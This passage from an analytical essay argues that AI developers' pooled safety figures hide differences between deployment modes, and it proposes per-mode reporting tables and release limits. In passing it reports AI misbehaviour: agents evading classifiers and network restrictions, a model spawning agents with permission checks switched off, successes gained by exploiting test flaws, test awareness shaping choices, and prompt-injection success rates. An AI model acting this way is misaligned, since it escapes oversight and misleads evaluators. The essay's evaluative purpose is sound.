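| Chat | Helping with a harmful request | Not stated | 3.66% | 1.46% (system prompt) |
| Coding agent | Not refusing a malicious request | 61 requests, 10 runs each | 11.0% | Not given |
| Computer use | Not refusing a malicious request | 112 tasks | 6.25% | Not given |
| Coding agent | Following injected instructions | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.56% | 0.18% (probes) |
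| Computer use | Following injected instructions | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.54% | 0.25% (probes) |
| Web browsing | Following injected instructions | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 3.70% | 0% (auto mode) |

Probes check what a tool returns for injected instructions before the model acts on it. Auto mode combines these probes with its classifier.

Readers can't use this table to rank the modes, because each mode had its own requests and attacks. The coding agent's 11% might reflect harder requests than chat's. Anthropic gives margins of error for chat but not for the agents. For the coding agent, the 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 14% if all 610 runs were independent, and 5% to 21% if repeating a request added no information.

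The table is more useful for judging safeguards. Without safeguards, browser attacks succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 in 29.7% of attempts, eight times as often as against Opus 5. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against either model. Someone who saw only the auto mode results would think the two models equally safe, which would be a serious mistake for a company building its own browser agent without those safeguards.

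Anthropic's browser test in Claude Cowork gives no figure for customers who don't use auto mode. Cowork always has probes on, but the test compared the model in auto mode with the model without any safeguards, a setup no Cowork customer has. Customers who have only the probes can infer little more than that their risk is probably somewhere between the two.

The card also has no section on long unattended runs or on how much human approval helps. It includes tests of what teams of agents can do, but few of how safe they are. Anthropic had Mythos 5 review a draft of the card's alignment assessment, and the review pointed out this gap. Early internal measurements suggested that Opus 5 can pass on other agents' claims to users without checking them. Anthropic says it plans to analyse such settings.

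Anthropic gives a single pooled rate for its own staff's use of Opus 5. Monitoring caught the model trying to get around classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is one model response, and a long agent session contains many. If sessions averaged 200 completions and none contained more than one such attempt, up to 2% of sessions could contain one.

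Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published two months later, reports that the model was broadly comparable to Opus 5 in conversation. As an agent, however, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, while helping most often with legitimate security work. A pooled rate could have hidden this difference, because the average would have barely changed if most of the tests had been chat.

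Developers are closing some of the gaps. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section in Anthropic's November card on the model's tendency to publish harmful content to public package registries, which Mythos 5 had done in one of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in the summer. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra splits some results by type of action and by whether the model had instructions to ask for confirmation.

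Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models separately for internal and external use. Anthropic considers such harm less likely to come from customers' use than from its own. It also judges that its defences would probably work in internal use, but is less confident about external use. Anthropic states these judgements in words rather than as failure rates, and the one about external use covers chat users and unattended agents together.

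### From the table to the headline

These cards report separate rates for several modes, so they do not support the premise in its original form. But readers can still rely on one number. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on the 0% in the browser test, though it noted that the result came from Anthropic's own software. The 0% applied only with auto mode on, and finding no successful attacks in 129 scenarios is compatible with a success rate of up to 2.3% for similar attacks.

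Picking the best cell from a table can mislead as much as averaging all the cells. The premise is more plausible if it refers to any single figure, pooled or not. But one news article is weak evidence of how buyers and regulators decide, and they may read the cards more carefully than headline writers do.

Developers also summarise their results in a single comparison. *Building strong safety evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations. A new model can meet that description and still be more dangerous than its predecessor in one mode.

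### What published guidance asks for

Two recent documents set out what evaluators should disclose. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is for outside organisations that test AI models. *What information should AI evaluators share?* is for evaluators of all kinds and comes from the AAIMES Network, an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI.

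| Information | OpenAI | AAIMES Network |
|---|---|---|
| What the test is meant to show | Yes | Yes |
| Model version and settings | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on attempts, time and computing | Yes | Not specifically |
| Confidence intervals | Not specifically | Yes, for almost all evaluations |
| Evaluator's conflicts of interest | Not specifically | Yes |
| A separate failure rate for each deployment mode | No | No |
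| Each mode's share of real use | No | No |

An evaluator could follow either document while thoroughly describing only one configuration. But the network asks evaluators to state the context of use, such as ordinary users, malicious users or healthcare, and to explain how far the results apply to other contexts. A pooled rate that mixes several contexts would hardly meet that request. The network describes its advice as consistent with NIST 800-2, guidance from the American standards institute.

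OpenAI's request for information on limits matters for long runs. In one UK AISI test of hacking ability, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest limit. A safety test that stops early may therefore not cover the mode customers use.

OpenAI leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, which is the most important question for unattended agents. It notes that a scaffold supporting longer runs may also change which unintended behaviours evaluators have to watch for. The joint government exercise is a more direct precedent for splitting results because it reported pass rates separately for each risk scenario.

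### Results split by hazard or by task

Two public websites already avoid giving models a single safety score. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, covers 78 models with 17 benchmarks. Its summary for Google's Gemini 4 Neon gives a 5.7% chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards on chemical weapons, a 6.2% chance for biological weapons, and an 8.0% rate of cheating on ordinary agent tasks. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the figures are 1.4%, 2.9% and 0.8%.

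But splitting results by hazard is not the same as splitting them by mode. The two weapons benchmarks use attacks in conversation, while the cheating benchmark tests agents, so these three figures do not show whether a model that refuses to explain a chemical weapon in chat would also refuse to order the ingredients as an agent. Coverage also differs, with 8 results for Gemini 4 Neon and 16 for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the two models' averages would be based on different sets of tests.

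*Key Findings*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026), scores agents separately on consistency, predictability, robustness and safety. It warns against relying on one benchmark because an agent's scores varied substantially between open-ended reasoning tasks and simulated airline customer service. The newest models broke safety rules less often overall, but serious violations remained, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind.

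Rabanser and colleagues also want stricter standards for agents that act on their own than for assistants whose work a person reviews. They consider a 90% success rate unacceptable for an automated system if nobody can predict the failures. They suggest moderate reliability may be enough when people check the output. That depends on how carefully people check, and Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts.

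### A reporting table

The table below shows how the developer in the 10,000-test example could report its results. Suppose that unattended runs make up 10% of use, 7% with one agent and 3% with several, and that the developer tested only single agents. The harm column shows the average damage from a failure relative to a failure in chat. All the figures are invented.

| Mode | Tests | Failures | Failure rate (95% interval) | Share of use | Harm per failure | Safeguards in force |
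|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 9,500 | 19 | 0.2% (0.13–0.31%) | 60% | 1 | Conversation filters |
| Supervised tool use | 450 | 9 | 2% (1.1–3.8%) | 30% | 5 | Filters, human approval |
| Unattended, one agent | 50 | 10 | 20% (11–33%) | 7% | 20 | Filters, sandbox |
| Unattended, several agents | Not tested | Not tested | Unknown | 3% | Unknown | Filters, sandbox |

The last row costs nothing to publish, and it changes what a reader can conclude about the overall failure rate. If the tested modes contribute R to that rate and untested modes make up a share U of use, the overall rate in use lies between R and R + U. Here the tested modes contribute

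0.6 × 0.2% + 0.3 × 2% + 0.07 × 20% = 2.12%

The overall rate is therefore between 2.1% and 5.1%, before allowing for chance. If teams of agents failed as often as single agents, the overall rate would be 2.72%, as in the original example.

Fifty runs are enough to publish a rate if the interval is included, though a developer might object that the sample is too small. The interval shows how uncertain the rate is and that it is very unlikely to be below about 11%. Leaving the row out would withhold the most important result in the table.

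#### Shares of use

Developers may consider the share of use in each mode a commercial secret, but even a range would be informative. Suppose a developer disclosed only that unattended runs make up between 5% and 15% of use and supervised tool use makes up 30%. If teams fail as often as single agents, the overall failure rate in use would be between 1.7% and 3.7%. That range is wide, but even its low end is far above the pooled test result of 0.38%.

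Anthropic has already published some figures of this kind, including the share of Claude Code sessions that start without permission checks. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) also reports that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 intervene in less than 5% of sessions on average.

An outside evaluator could check the exact shares and publish only a range. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It has instead begun giving the nonprofit evaluator METR access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its conclusions.

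Earlier reviews had much less access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. A reviewer who sees only a developer's report cannot verify shares of use, because that requires the developer's logs.

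#### Safeguards and fallback models

The safeguards column has to describe what happens when a safeguard intervenes. When Fable 5's safeguards detect a risky topic, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. A failure rate for "Fable 5" can therefore include failures by both models.

The fallback model can be the weaker of the two. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post on Fable 5.1, reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model. If so, developers could not locate the weakness from a single rate for the product. Opus 5 also scored slightly worse on some measures of alignment when it could fall back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic still considers the combination safer overall, because Opus 4.8 is less capable of doing harm.

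Publishing rates by mode and safeguard could help attackers choose a target. The risk depends on whether the attacker can choose the mode. Someone planning a prompt injection usually can't choose how the victim runs the agent, but someone who wants help with a crime can pick the mode with the lowest refusal rate. The AAIMES Network recommends withholding dangerous test questions and the details of successful attacks, and sharing them only with developers and trusted bodies. A percentage reveals much less than a working attack, and Anthropic already publishes such percentages.

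#### Tests that the model recognised

Another column could give the share of tests in which the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines the November card for Mythos 5.2. A reading of the model's internal activity suggested that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts from an automated behaviour audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

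Even without such an estimate, the limit derived earlier for recognised tests applies. If the method found every case, the failure rate in the other 57% of transcripts could be at most 1/0.57 (about 1.75) times the average.

### Rules for publishing the table

Even a well-designed table can mislead if the developer chooses its contents after seeing the results. The following rules address this, but some are better supported than others.

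| Rule | Support |
|---|---|
| Define the modes before testing | Statistical theory; New York's changing definitions of risk factors made its results hard to interpret |
| Publish how many runs were left out of each mode, and why | Experts in Massachusetts rejected most of the exclusions that hospitals requested |
| Give the weights with every pooled rate | Arithmetic: the same results give 0.38% or 2.72%, depending on the weights |
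| List the modes that were not tested | A proposal, supported by the gaps that the incidents of 2026 exposed |
| Show the worst mode next to the average | A proposal; no known test of whether it improves decisions |
| Set a separate limit for each mode | A proposal with partial precedents |

Excluding runs can greatly change the failure rate of a mode that has few of them. Suppose the developer made 60 unattended runs but dropped ten because of technical faults. If all ten were failures, the failure rate would be 33% instead of the reported 20%, and if none were, it would be 17%. A reader who knows the number of exclusions can calculate this range.

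Evaluators may also have to rescore runs, which can change the results substantially. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that would take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests. Once METR stopped counting those, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. OpenAI uses this case to argue that evaluators should explain which results they disqualified and how much doing so changed the outcome.

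The worst mode's rate needs a confidence interval because the most extreme rate among many small samples may be due to chance, as in the hospital league tables.

Readers may find all this too much to take in, so a short summary above the table could help. For the example, it could read: "Between 2.1% and 5.1% of uses fail. The worst tested mode, one unattended agent, fails in 20% of runs (11–33%). We have not tested 3% of use." The summary should put the worst mode beside the average, not in a footnote, since newspapers apparently ignored the disclaimers that accompanied the first American hospital death rates.

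A standard form for every developer would make results easier to compare. The AAIMES Network supports templates, but warns that rigid ones could encourage developers to game them. A form with a fixed list of modes would also go out of date quickly. A reasonable compromise is to require every developer to report results for a few common modes and let them add others.

### A limit for each mode

A company can use the table to decide which modes to allow. It first has to decide how much expected harm to accept each time someone uses mode k. If that amount is Aₖ and the average harm from a failure is hₖ, the highest acceptable failure rate is

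Lₖ = Aₖ / hₖ

In the next table, the unit of harm is one chat failure. The company accepts more harm from an unattended run than from a chat reply because the run does far more work. The accepted amounts are invented, and choosing them is a value judgement that can't be settled by testing.

| Mode | Accepted harm per use | Harm per failure | Limit | Measured interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
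| Chat | 0.01 | 1 | 1% | 0.13–0.31% | Release |
| Supervised tool use | 0.1 | 5 | 2% | 1.1–3.8% | Test further |
| Unattended, one agent | 1 | 20 | 5% | 11–33% | Withhold |
| Unattended, several agents | 1 | Unknown | Unknown | Not tested | Withhold |

The company releases a mode if the whole interval is below the limit and withholds it if the whole interval is above the limit. The interval for supervised tool use includes the limit. About 750 new tests with a failure rate of 1% would bring the top of the interval down to the limit of 2%. If the true rate is close to 2%, even thousands of tests might not show whether it is above or below the limit, and the company would do better to improve the safeguards.

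A developer can use the same method to estimate the cost of releasing a withheld mode. Suppose a new classifier reduced the failure rate of a single unattended agent from 20% to 2%. The developer would then need about 200 runs to show that the mode is under its 5% limit, which would cost $40,000 at the $200 a run assumed earlier. A small company might find this expensive, but it could keep the mode switched off and still sell the others.

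Anthropic already releases one model under different conditions. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on hacking and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* for the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, states in each section which version the company tested, so readers can match results to the version they have. This is only a partial precedent for limits by mode, because the versions differ in their safeguards, not in whether anyone supervises them.

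Withholding a mode works only if customers can't recreate it. A developer can remove unattended runs from its own app, but a company that buys access to the model can write a scaffold that approves every action automatically. That company's product may also lack the safeguards in the developer's app. In long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Opus 5 responded appropriately 90% of the time on Anthropic's own website and 69% without the website's system prompt, each with a margin of error of 9 points. Anthropic encourages companies that build on its models to add similar safeguards, but this is weaker than limiting how they can deploy the models.

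Once a developer lets anyone download a model, it can no longer withhold any mode, so it would have to apply the limits to every plausible mode before release, including those with all safeguards removed.

Models can also change the mode themselves. Anthropic found that, in very rare cases during internal use, Mythos 5.1 had started other agents with their permission checks switched off. A run that began as supervised could then include actions that nobody approved. The developer should count such a run under the mode it started in and record the change as a failure, or the supervised mode will look safer than it is. The developer also needs controls outside the model that stop an agent from switching off permission checks.
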